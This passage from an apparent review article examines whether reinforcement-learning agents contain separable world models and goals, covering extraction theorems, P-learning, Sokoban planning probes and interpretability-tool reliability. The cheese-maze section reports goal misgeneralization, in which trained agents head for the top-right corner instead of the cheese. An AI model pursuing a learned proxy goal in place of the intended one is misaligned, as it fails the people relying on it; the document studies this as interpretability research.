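Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. For random choice, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent in the corridor that tosses a coin for its first move gets at least half the best possible chance of success for every k without having learned anything about the floor. Cifuentes also simplifies the goals so that the proof needs only those that combine two sequences, whereas the two alternatives above, written out in full, list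 all 1,024 orders in which ten successes and failures can occur.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem is uninformative for agents whose goals have a depth of 1, meaning that they pursue only outcomes of their next action. Richens and colleagues therefore prove separately that even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability.

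Suppose the agent is in cell 2 and must be in cell 3 at the next step. If it moves right, we learn that *right* is at least as likely to work as *left*. But moving right would be optimal whether both actions work with probability 0.9 or both with probability 0.1, so the choice doesn't reveal the probability. A longer goal solves this problem by making the agent compare success with failure for the same action instead of comparing two actions.

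### A test with a hidden model

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of up to 600 repetitions, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant that the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them.

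However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, while the extraction method used only the resulting choices. The experiment is a good check that the method finds a model when an agent has one and uses it, but it is not evidence that agents without a built-in model develop one.

### P-learning

Letcher and colleagues studied agents that lack a built-in model. Q-learning takes the world as fixed and adjusts the Q-values until they satisfy Bellman's equation. Their method, P-learning, reverses this by holding the Q-values fixed and adjusting a candidate world until it satisfies the same equation.

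For a goal-conditioned agent, the equation is

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and r(s′, g) is the reward for arriving in s′ when the goal is g. The researcher knows the rewards and the discount, and can compute V from the Q-values and the policy. The part in square brackets is therefore a known number, M(g, s′), which is what arriving in s′ is worth under goal g. Only the probabilities P are unknown, and each goal supplies one linear equation about them. Together the equations form the system

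M P(s, a) = Q(s, a)

in which M is a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each state. P(s, a) lists the probabilities of the next states, and Q(s, a) lists the Q-values for the different goals.

In the original corridor, where every move succeeds, two of the rows of M are:

| Goal | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
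| Cell 2 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

If the researcher knows that each move from a given cell always has the same outcome, she only needs to find the column that matches the Q-value. With the goal at cell 4, all five numbers differ. The Q-value of moving right from cell 2 is 0.9, so that move leads to cell 3. The Q-value of moving left from cell 0 is 0.656, which matches cell 0 itself, so she can recover the wall too.

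When the goal is cell 2, cells 1 and 3 have the same value, so the Q-value of 0.9 for moving right from cell 0 fits both a step to cell 1 and a jump to cell 3. The two worlds are value equivalent for this agent, and no analysis of these Q-values can distinguish them. Training the agent on goal 4 as well would make it possible to tell them apart.

### The rank of M

Matching columns is not enough if moves can have random outcomes. With the goal at cell 4, a Q-value of 0.9 for moving right from cell 2 also fits a world in which the agent jumps to cell 4 with probability 9/19 and otherwise stays put. A second goal at cell 0 rules out that world, because the move would then have a Q-value of 0.737 under the second goal, and the agent's Q-value is 0.729.

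In general, the number of independent constraints is the rank of M, which is the number of linearly independent rows. If the rank equals the number of states, only one set of probabilities fits. In the corridor, this happens when all five cells serve as goals.

When the rank is lower, the answer depends partly on where P-learning starts. In its simplest form, P-learning begins with a guess P₀ and repeatedly reduces the mismatch between MP and Q. Letcher and colleagues prove that it converges to

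P = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

where I is the identity matrix and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The first term is what the Q-values determine. The second is the part of the guess that they leave open, and it vanishes when M has full rank. With only the goal at cell 2, a researcher who starts from the guess that moving right from cell 0 leads to cell 3 will end with the same guess, because it already fits.

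In a finite deterministic world, one goal is enough to recover the world model for almost every possible reward function, except in symmetrical cases like the goal at cell 2. In a finite stochastic world, a general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. Values for the same goal under other discounts or policies can't always substitute for more goals.

Real agents' Q-values are approximate. In the corridor with goal 4, the two closest columns differ by 0.073, so the proof guarantees a correct map only if each Q-value is within about 0.013 of its true value.

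### FourRooms, Reacher and MountainCar

Letcher and colleagues tested the method on three versions of FourRooms, a grid of 68 cells. They trained neural networks to output Q-values and extracted a model from them. They then trained new policies only in that model and measured how well those policies did on two unseen tasks in the real grid.

| Version | Effect of a move | Goals | Result on unseen tasks |
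|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One cell in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | The chosen direction half the time, otherwise a quarter turn to either side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As in the deterministic version, but four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first two results needed some help. In the deterministic version, each cell had its own random penalty, so no two cells had the same value. With only a reward at the goal, cells at equal distances from it would have been indistinguishable, as in the corridor. In the windy version, the extraction method started with a list of which cells were neighbours, so it had to find only 5 probabilities for each move instead of 68. The teleporting result is more impressive because it had neither form of help and the theory guarantees success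 only with 68 goals.

In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the agent trained on four goal positions for the fingertip. Its Q-values were poor, with an error equal to 57% of their natural variation, whereas the extracted model's error was only 0.012%. Part of this accuracy may come from the model's form, which starts from the approximation that the arm's state barely changes between steps, and this is nearly right when the steps are short.

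The planning results are harder to dismiss. New policies trained inside the extracted model did almost as well as optimal ones at reaching a more distant point, a given pair of joint angles, or a given pair of joint velocities. None of the original agent's training goals involved velocity, but its Q-values for positions had to reflect it because the fingertip's next position depends on how fast the joints are moving.

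In MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, one agent trained on four positions and another on four velocities. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues infer that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. The shared errors could also come from the extraction, which used the same kind of network and the same settings for both agents.

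Almost any set of Q-values, including an untrained network's, yields a single best-fitting model if there are enough goals, so the extracted model is evidence that the agent has learned something only if it is accurate. In Reacher, Letcher and colleagues compared networks of 42 sizes and found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the agent's performance and the accuracy of the extracted model. We would expect this correlation if good agents rely on good models, but also if larger networks simply learn better Q-values, since the agent's actions and the extracted model are both computed from those values.

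### Extractable information and a model in use

The main objection to calling these results world models is that the researcher supplies the rewards, the discount and Bellman's equation, and then solves for the transitions. The agent only has to compare Q-values. Similarly, a table of distances between cities contains enough information to draw a map, but someone who looks up which of two cities is nearer doesn't need a map. On Millikan's theory, a representation needs a consumer, and the researcher may be the only consumer of the extracted model.

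The map can also be wrong while the agent still behaves correctly. Adding 10 to every entry in the Q-table does not change the agent's moves, but it puts every Q-value above 10.6, while the largest number in the goal-4 row of M is 9.9, for cell 3. Matching columns then gives a world in which every move leads to cell 3. The agent still walks straight to cell 4, which it could hardly do if it relied on that model.

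In Reacher, too, the trained agent could not pursue velocity goals itself. Letcher and colleagues had to extract its world model and train new policies in it. They speak of hidden generalisation capabilities, but so far only the agent and the extraction method together have these capabilities.

To extract a world model, the researcher must also know the agent's goal, because a mistake about the goal leads to a mistake about the world model. If she wrongly believes that the reward is at cell 0 and that episodes end there, she will conclude that moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 0, because that move has a Q-value of 1 and only a move into the goal has that value. Richens and colleagues compare their method, which derives a world model from a policy and a goal, with two older kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning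 derives a goal from a policy and a world model. All three start with two of these items, so none can separate a policy alone into a description of the world and a goal.

The best reply to the objection is that the information must still come from the agent. Neither the rewards nor Bellman's equation specifies which cells are adjacent, and Richens and colleagues' method uses only the agent's choices given different goals, without rewards or Q-values. In their setting, the information also affects what the agent does. In the slippery corridor, the first move depends both on k, which is part of the goal, and on something in the agent that reflects the probability of 0.7. Combining the two to choose an action looks much like practical inference.

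The agent could instead have memorised a separate answer for every k. Richens and colleagues accept this kind of limit. They say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else in particular. A defender can answer that memorising becomes impractical as goals multiply, whereas one model works for all of them. Letcher and colleagues cite a proof that in some environments the transition rule can be represented exponentially more compactly than the optimal Q-values. In such environments, limited capacity would favour a network that stores the rule.

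This argument is plausible for large environments, but it does not apply to the FourRooms agents. Even with every cell as a goal, FourRooms has only 18,496 Q-values, and the networks had over three million weights, more than enough to store each value separately.

A better test would be to change one fact about the world, let the agent learn about the change while pursuing one goal, and check whether its behaviour also changes for other goals. Suppose an agent has learned to reach every cell of the corridor by pressing buttons. A researcher reverses the buttons in cell 2 and lets the agent practise there with goal 4 only. She turns off hindsight relabelling, because it would update the other goals from the same experience. She then gives the agent goal 0. An agent that uses one model for all its goals should press the newly correct button at once, while an agent with separate values for each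 goal should press the old button until it has practised with goal 0 too. P-learning could recover an accurate map from either agent before the change, so the map alone would not show which kind of agent it came from.

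## Policies with no separate model or goal

Researchers have also applied probes, patching and steering to fused policies, which have no separate component for a world model or a goal. The most detailed results come from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle that is hard to solve without planning ahead.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull, so a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. DRC, a network design from 2019, learns to play Sokoban well by model-free reinforcement learning. The network is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one move to the next, and it updates them in three rounds, or ticks, before each move. Its activations form grids, called channels, with the same layout as the board, so every square has its own set of numbers.

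Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to read two facts about each square:

- Agent approach direction: whether the agent will step onto the square again, and if so, from which side it will next arrive.
- Box push direction: whether a box will leave the square again, and if so, which way the next one will go.

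The correct labels for both facts depend on what the agent does in the rest of the episode. Probes that read the network's activations at a single square did far better than probes that read the board itself. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares helped very little, so the network seems to store information about each square's future in the activations at that square.

The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In the levels that Bush and colleagues show, these routes grow over successive ticks, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several grow at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a planning method that works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. In some levels, the network started with an impossible direct route and replaced it with a longer one.

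These examples are illustrations, but an average over 1,000 episodes also supports the view that the plan develops over time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes predicted its later behaviour better with each extra tick. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a DRC agent sometimes gives itself extra time by walking in a circle before it pushes a box. Its decoded plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

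The plan also carries over between moves in newer agents. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) probed two recurrent Sokoban agents that make only one pass through their layers per move. The probes initially found more of the future moves in the four-layer agent than in the two-layer one, but the smaller agent caught up within a few moves, and both played almost equally well.

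### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses its plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

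| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result for boxes in layer 1 is fairly weak, because random vectors of similar size succeeded surprisingly often and their success varied widely. The other results are convincing. The edits specified only the start of the long route, and in the examples shown, the network filled in the rest of the plan, which would not happen if the vector merely promoted the next move.

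Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on difficult standard levels, editing the plan at one square and checking the next move. Edits to a box's direction worked 49% of the time on average, or 82.5% if an edit counted as a success when any alternative direction worked without obviously trapping the box. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the looser measure, although a probe could predict the agent's direction reasonably well. When the edits stopped, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

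### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of a DRC network without using probes and found 59 that store paths. In a typical one, a high number at a square means that a box there will move right. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier ticks, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

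Editing the path channels for boxes changed the agent's move 86% of the time, slightly more often than editing with the earlier box probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own path changed its move 53% of the time, compared with 21% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had also relied on channels that only correlate with the plan. They add that the channels for the agent's path matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which helps explain why edits to the agent's route worked so much better in Bush and colleagues' special levels.

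A simplified version of the planning process works in the corridor. Suppose the agent is in cell 0, the goal is cell 4, and one channel stores the plan to move right. The network first marks cell 0 and cell 3, from which a move to the right reaches the goal. It then applies a kernel, a small set of weights shared by every cell, which extends the first mark forwards to cell 1 and the second backwards to cell 2. Cells 0 to 3 are now all marked, and the agent can follow the marks to the goal.

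The kernel is useful only because moving right takes the agent one cell to the right, so its weights contain part of the transition rule. The extraction theorems show that a researcher can compute such a rule from an agent's choices, but here the network itself uses the rule to plan. In the real network, other kernels extend paths around corners. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the kernels pass back along a path until the dead end disappears. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Both routes stayed active when Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights responsible for this suppression. Multiplying the path-extending kernels by 1.4 allowed a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. The same mechanisms appeared in four more networks trained from different random starts.

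This is the best evidence so far for separable parts in a fused policy, but the parts are in the weights. One set of weights encodes what moves do, and another starts paths at the targets. If the split is real, reversing the first set should make the agent plan as if moves had different effects, while changing the second should make it take boxes somewhere else. Scaling up the kernels doesn't test this, because it strengthens the paths without changing what the weights encode about moves.

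The agent's preference for short routes is harder to locate. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none, so they tentatively concluded that the network does not compare complete plans by value. The 2025 study suggests that the path activations themselves act somewhat like Q-values, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network selects the path with the higher activation. But they don't decrease with the length of the path, even though each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The network tends to select short routes because their two halves meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. An aim can therefore influence behaviour through the timing of a computation, even if no feature represents that aim.

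### Is a planned push a forecast or an instruction?

Suppose a feature indicates that a box will go right from a certain square. It works well as a forecast, since the 2024 box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. It also works as an instruction, because editing it changes what the agent does. The feature therefore resembles an intention, which Millikan thinks is probably a pushmi-pullyu representation, whose content both describes and directs.

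The evidence for the directive role is stronger than the evidence for the descriptive one. On Millikan's theory, the feature is descriptive only if some part of the network relies on it being true, and the forecasts could be accurate even if nothing in the network uses the plan this way.

The critic, which estimates the return, is a good candidate for using the plan descriptively. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it counts the squares with active path channels, which would indicate how many steps remain. One could test this by editing the channels to lengthen the planned route and reading the critic's estimate before the agent moves. If the critic relies on the plan, its estimate should fall by roughly 0.1 for each extra step. Even then, the plan's descriptive role would matter mainly in training, because the critic does not choose moves.

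The network could use a planned push more directly, within planning itself. To push a box right, the agent has to walk to the box's left side, so a planned push also contains information about where the agent needs to go. If the network uses the planned push to work out the walk, the push serves as a premise. The published editing experiments measure what the agent does next, so they do not isolate this step.

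For now, the Sokoban plan seems best described as made up of single features that are both descriptive and directive. This is compatible with the separation in the weights, just as a person can form one intention from a separate belief and desire.

### The cheese maze

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal instead of a plan. It examined one of the networks from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Those networks had learned to find cheese in mazes where it was always in or near the top right corner, and they often went there even when the cheese was somewhere else. The network it examined had trained with cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares.

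About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also carry its location.

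The study calls these channels goal representations, but they could also represent the fact that cheese is at a certain place. When the replacement activations indicated cheese far from the top right, the agent ignored it, as it often ignores real cheese there. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Both results make sense if the channels describe where the cheese is and later layers determine whether the agent pursues it. They might also make sense if the channels contain an instruction that a stronger pull towards the corner can override.

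The agent could also navigate around the walls to some of the edited locations, so later layers must combine the mark with the layout of the maze. This suggests that the representation of the destination is partly separable. But the edits worked less well far from the usual route to the top right, and the study did not test for a double dissociation, which would also require editing the network's representation of the walls.

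Later work on maze agents has found features more closely tied to action. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer amount to instructions such as "go up" or "go right". When the cheese is in its usual region, following these channels leads the agent to it, but when the cheese is elsewhere, following them often leads the agent to the top right. Like the hen's call, these channels seem to link a situation directly to a response.

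*Searching for Goals* looked for something more flexible in another agent, and concluded that the agent has goal-conditioned reflexes that a researcher can partly redirect, but no long-term reasoning that can be redirected towards a new goal. A forum version, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, adds that retraining only a few weights identified small sets of weights that determine which rewards the agent maximises. As in the Sokoban network, the separable part may be in the weights.

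### What actors and critics encode

Many model-free agents do have two parts, an actor and a critic. It is tempting to treat them as counterparts of a world model and a goal, but they divide the work differently. Suppose the goal in the corridor is cell 2:

| Cell | Best move | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *right* | 0.9 |
| 1 | *right* | 1 |
| 3 | *left* | 1 |
| 4 | *left* | 0.9 |

The actor can treat cells 0 and 1 as the same, and also 3 and 4, while the critic can group 0 with 4 and 1 with 3. Neither grouping contains enough information for the other part to do its job.

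In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) argue from such differences that the most compact representation for an actor will generally not suit a critic. They trained agents on the 16 video games of the Procgen suite with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The actor and critic shared most of their network in some agents and had separate networks in others. The table shows how much more or less information the separate representations contained than the shared one.

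| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether one state directly follows another | −96% | +324% |

The critic's representation contained much more information than the actor's about how states follow one another, probably because the value of a state depends on the states that come after it. So the critic combines information about the world's dynamics with information about reward, rather than representing the goal alone. The actor lost almost all information about how states follow one another and kept what it needed to select an action.

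Garcin and colleagues describe an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor's most compact representation has only two states, one for parts it should accept and one for parts it should reject. The first state indicates that the part is good and leads the agent to accept it, and it has no other use. This is almost exactly a pushmi-pullyu representation, and it arises because compression removes everything that could serve another purpose.

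Real actors were not this simple. The separate actor contained 37% more information about value, although it wasn't trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the critic's influence on training, which leads the agent into situations where observations contain more information about value. The actor's network extracted about the same share of the available information as before. Separate networks can therefore still affect each other's contents through shared experience.

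These measurements show what information is present, but not which information affects behaviour. They suggest that separating the actor from the critic separates two tasks, but that each part can still mix facts about the world with the consequences of pursuing a goal.

### Agents that group states differently

The learning method also affects what a network treats as similar. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared PPO with DQN, which trains a network to output Q-values. Both agents learned to navigate a maze with six successive forks, and their networks were identical except for the output layers.

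Halvagal and colleagues measured the similarity of the networks' activations for pairs of states. The DQN agent had similar activations for states that are equivalent by symmetry, such as cells 0 and 4 when the goal is cell 2. The PPO agent had similar activations for states with the same best action, such as cells 0 and 1. In the maze, only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also equivalent by symmetry.

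DQN also differs from PPO in that it learns from stored experience, some of it collected by older versions of its policy. To check whether this explained the result, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent that learns values, as DQN does, but only from its current policy's experience, as PPO does. This agent grouped states as DQN did, so the difference in grouping seems to come from learning values instead of adjusting the policy directly.

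Symmetrical states in this maze also have the same value, so DQN may simply group states by value. The result therefore doesn't establish that DQN learns the structure of the world while PPO learns only what to do. The pattern was weaker for mirrored pictures of Pong. In Atari games, DQN usually benefited more than PPO from earlier training on another game. This would fit a better grasp of structure, but the two algorithms differ in other ways too.

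The language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct showed both kinds of grouping when it received the maze as text. It grouped states by best action in every format, but its grouping of symmetrical states exceeded what their depth in the maze would explain only when the text drew the maze as a tree. None of these results shows a separate goal or world model, because a network can group states by value or by action without any part that represents the layout alone or the destination alone.

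### Predicting goals from training

Researchers can learn something about an agent's goals without looking inside it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents on a second object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, including combinations it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

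The agents' choices were consistent. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, Brown and Young scored each object from some of an agent's choices between pairs of objects, then used the scores to predict its other choices. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second.

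Brown and Young then tried to predict preferences from the training sequence alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent's preferences by a list of ten numbers w, one for each colour and shape. The value of an object with features φ is

v = φ · Sw

where S is a matrix that makes some features easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect another. A higher value makes the agent more likely to reach the object. Training on a goal changes w until the goal's value reaches a fixed level 1/τ, which is approximately the update

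w ← w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Suppose that 1/τ is 2 and that S has no effect. Training then raises the numbers for the goal's colour and shape equally until they add up to 2. An agent that trains on a red cross and then on a red ring changes as follows:

| Stage | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

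The second stage adds only 0.5 to *ring* because *red* already supplies half of the required value. The red cross now has a value of 2.5 and the red ring only 2, so this simple version predicts that the agent will prefer its old goal. If the training order were reversed, it would prefer the ring. Brown and Young observed similar effects in their agents. A shared feature became stronger, the new feature gained less value than usual, and the order of training could change the final preferences.

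They fitted one set of 57 parameters to data from 298 agents. The method predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tried, and a version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for little of the overall variation. Each agent came from a single training run, and all used PPO and the same kind of network.

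These results are good evidence that a fused policy can have stable preferences that depend on its history. They do not help decide between separable parts and features with both roles, because the ten numbers are part of Brown and Young's equations and need not correspond to anything in the network. An agent could have the same preferences if it stored a value for each colour and shape, or if training had left it with reflexes that some objects trigger more strongly than others.

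## What the reference cases license us to infer

Suppose a tool correctly locates the world model and the goal in LeWM. A researcher then applies it to a maze-solving network that nobody built with such parts. The case for trusting its verdict has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The tool finds a split between world model and goal in agents that have one.
2. It does not report a split in agents that have none.
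3. Fused policies are similar enough to the reference cases for the tool to behave the same way on them.
4. So the tool's verdict on a fused policy is evidence about whether that policy has a split.

Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and the strength of the conclusion varies with them.

### Hits and false alarms

Take 200 agents, half of them with a split. With invented figures, the tool's verdicts might be:

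| | Tool reports a split | Tool reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents with a split | 90 | 10 |
| 100 agents without a split | 30 | 70 |

Of the 120 agents with a positive verdict, 90 have a split, so a positive verdict raises the probability of a split from 50% to 75%. Of the 80 with a negative verdict, 10 have one, so a negative verdict lowers it to 12.5%. In general, if h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the probability of a split beforehand,

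P(split | positive) = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

P(split | negative) = (1 − h)p / [(1 − h)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)]

Both formulas contain f, so a researcher who has tested her tool only on agents with a split can't compute either probability. A positive verdict would be conclusive if f were 0, but either verdict would leave the probability at 50% if f were also 90%.

The starting probability matters too. If only one fused policy in ten has a split, a positive result from the same tool raises the probability of a split to just 25%. Splits might well be that rare if Amir and colleagues are right about how goals shape world models.

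No study seems to have measured h or f for splits of this kind, but tests of tools that search for circuits provide some evidence. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three methods on 16 of the InterpBench transformers, whose circuits are known. Missed connections made up 72% to 81% of each method's errors, and false connections the rest. But each of these networks had a circuit to find, so the figures don't show how often the methods would report one where there was none.

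Tests on random networks are less reassuring. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders often got similar interpretability scores on trained and random networks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, flexible mappings perfectly matched random language models to an algorithm for a grammatical task. Simpler mappings were enough after more training, so a tool's need for a complex mapping is a useful warning sign.

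### A false alarm that looks like a pushmi-pullyu feature

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a false alarm that is especially relevant here. A network may have one direction in its activations that tracks a fact about the input and an unrelated direction that controls the output. Searching for features by swapping parts of activations between runs can join the two into a single "feature" that the network doesn't use.

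Suppose the corridor agent has two activations. The first, x, is 2 when the lamp is on and −2 when it is off, and nothing in the agent uses it. The second, y, makes the agent go right when it is positive and left when it is negative. In the runs that the researcher records, y is always 1. She now swaps the sum x + y between runs and leaves the difference x − y alone:

| Run that she edits | Run that supplies x + y | Result | Move |
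|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on: x = 2, y = 1 | Lamp off: x + y = −1 | x = 0, y = −1 | *left* |
| Lamp off: x = −2, y = 1 | Lamp on: x + y = 3 | x = 0, y = 3 | *right* |

The agent ignores the lamp, even though the sum seems to register the lamp and turn the agent accordingly, much as the hen's call registers food and moves the chick.

Sutter and colleagues produced such features in real language models. In Pythia-1B, they found a feature through which the subject's gender seemed to determine whether the verb was singular or plural, though English has no such rule. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found an apparent feature for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random directions left accuracy at about 99.1%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is good but not conclusive evidence that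 the model doesn't use the feature.

Ordinary runs provide another check. With a genuine feature for singular and plural, their activations already lay in the region that produces the matching verb, but with the false features they did not. In the corridor, the edit suggests that "lamp off" means "go left", but the agent goes right in ordinary runs when the lamp is off.

### Labels taken from the wiring

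The hit rate is only as reliable as the builder's labels. An agent's wiring shows which parts are connected, but training may lead those parts to share work that the builder meant to keep apart. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) demonstrated this with networks of two 25-neuron modules. Each module received a picture of one digit and needed only one fact about the other digit, whether it was odd or even. The modules specialised strongly in their own digits only when they were almost completely separated, and even with about one in nine of the possible connections between them, they specialised only weakly.

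Wrong labels can make a good tool look worse than it is. Suppose 20 of the 100 agents in the "split" group mix the two functions despite their separate wiring. The tool in the example would report a split in 72 of the other 80 and in 6 of these 20. Its measured hit rate would then be 78% instead of 90%, while a tool that only detected separate wiring would score 100%.

Circuit research has a similar problem. In one language-model task that Geng and colleagues studied, the reference circuit reproduced only 34% of the full model's answers, and several search methods found circuits of the same size that did better.

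This is a reason to choose reference cases carefully rather than to give up on them. MuZero is a poor choice because its model is inaccurate about moves it rarely makes. LeWM is better because its world model never receives a goal in training and so cannot learn to serve a particular one. Béna and Goodman's modules specialised more when the two digits varied independently, when the modules were small and when each had its own input. This suggests that a builder could encourage specialisation by using small modules and varying goals independently of scenes. She should then check the labels with experiments that don't rely on the tool she is testing, since otherwise the tool's mistakes could be counted as correct.

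### Planted splits and trained ones

Even a correctly labeled agent may be a poor guide to fused policies, because a split between descriptive and directive representations could be easier to find when a designer imposes it than when it arises on its own in training. Researchers have studied a similar problem with "model organisms", language models they train to have a known quirk in order to test tools on them.

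*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies 33 model organisms trained on narrow sets of examples. Researchers could tell what the training was about by comparing each model's activations with the original model's, even on unrelated text. The paper describes these traces as artificially strong compared with those left by realistic training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted quirks in models, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts, using several methods for each quirk. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another network's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models where it had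 been planted directly, but only 16.3% of the time in "students" that had learned it from such a model's answers. The best planting method for one quirk was often not the best for another.

Suppose the hit rate for splits fell by the same factor, from 90% on reference cases to 36% on fused policies, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 30%. A positive verdict would then raise the probability of a split from 50% to only 55%, and a negative one would lower it to 48%. The tool would be almost useless on fused policies, and we couldn't tell this from its results on the reference cases.

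The comparison is loose, since a fondness for submarines is very different from a world model. But it suggests testing tools on reference cases built in many ways, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend for model organisms. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that builders should check more than the planted behaviour, because narrow training can damage a model's other abilities. In its experiments, models' results on these wider checks were related to how well tools recovered what researchers had planted.

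Training students is less helpful for splits, because an agent that imitates LeWM's moves need not have copied its split, whereas researchers can confirm from a student's answers that it has learned a quirk. A better approach is to build a series of agents that increasingly resemble fused policies. The designer could start with LeWM, then let reward shape the latent state, and then merge the modules into one network with a training penalty like InterpBench's to preserve the split. If the tool's hit rate stays steady along the series, it is more reasonable to expect the same rate for fused policies. The series should also include competent agents without a split, since the false-alarm rate may change as well.

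### Other ways to divide the same behaviour

A more radical doubt is that there may be no fact for the tool to find. Perhaps any behaviour can be described as the product of a world model and a goal, so that the split between them is part of the analyst's description rather than part of the agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person's policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases and false beliefs. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and still produce the policy.

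Suppose the two-button agent always presses the right button in cells 1, 2 and 3. Each row of this table explains its behaviour equally well:

| Belief about the right button | Reward | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| It moves me right | 1 at cell 4 | Maximises the return |
| It moves me left | 1 at cell 0 | Maximises the return |
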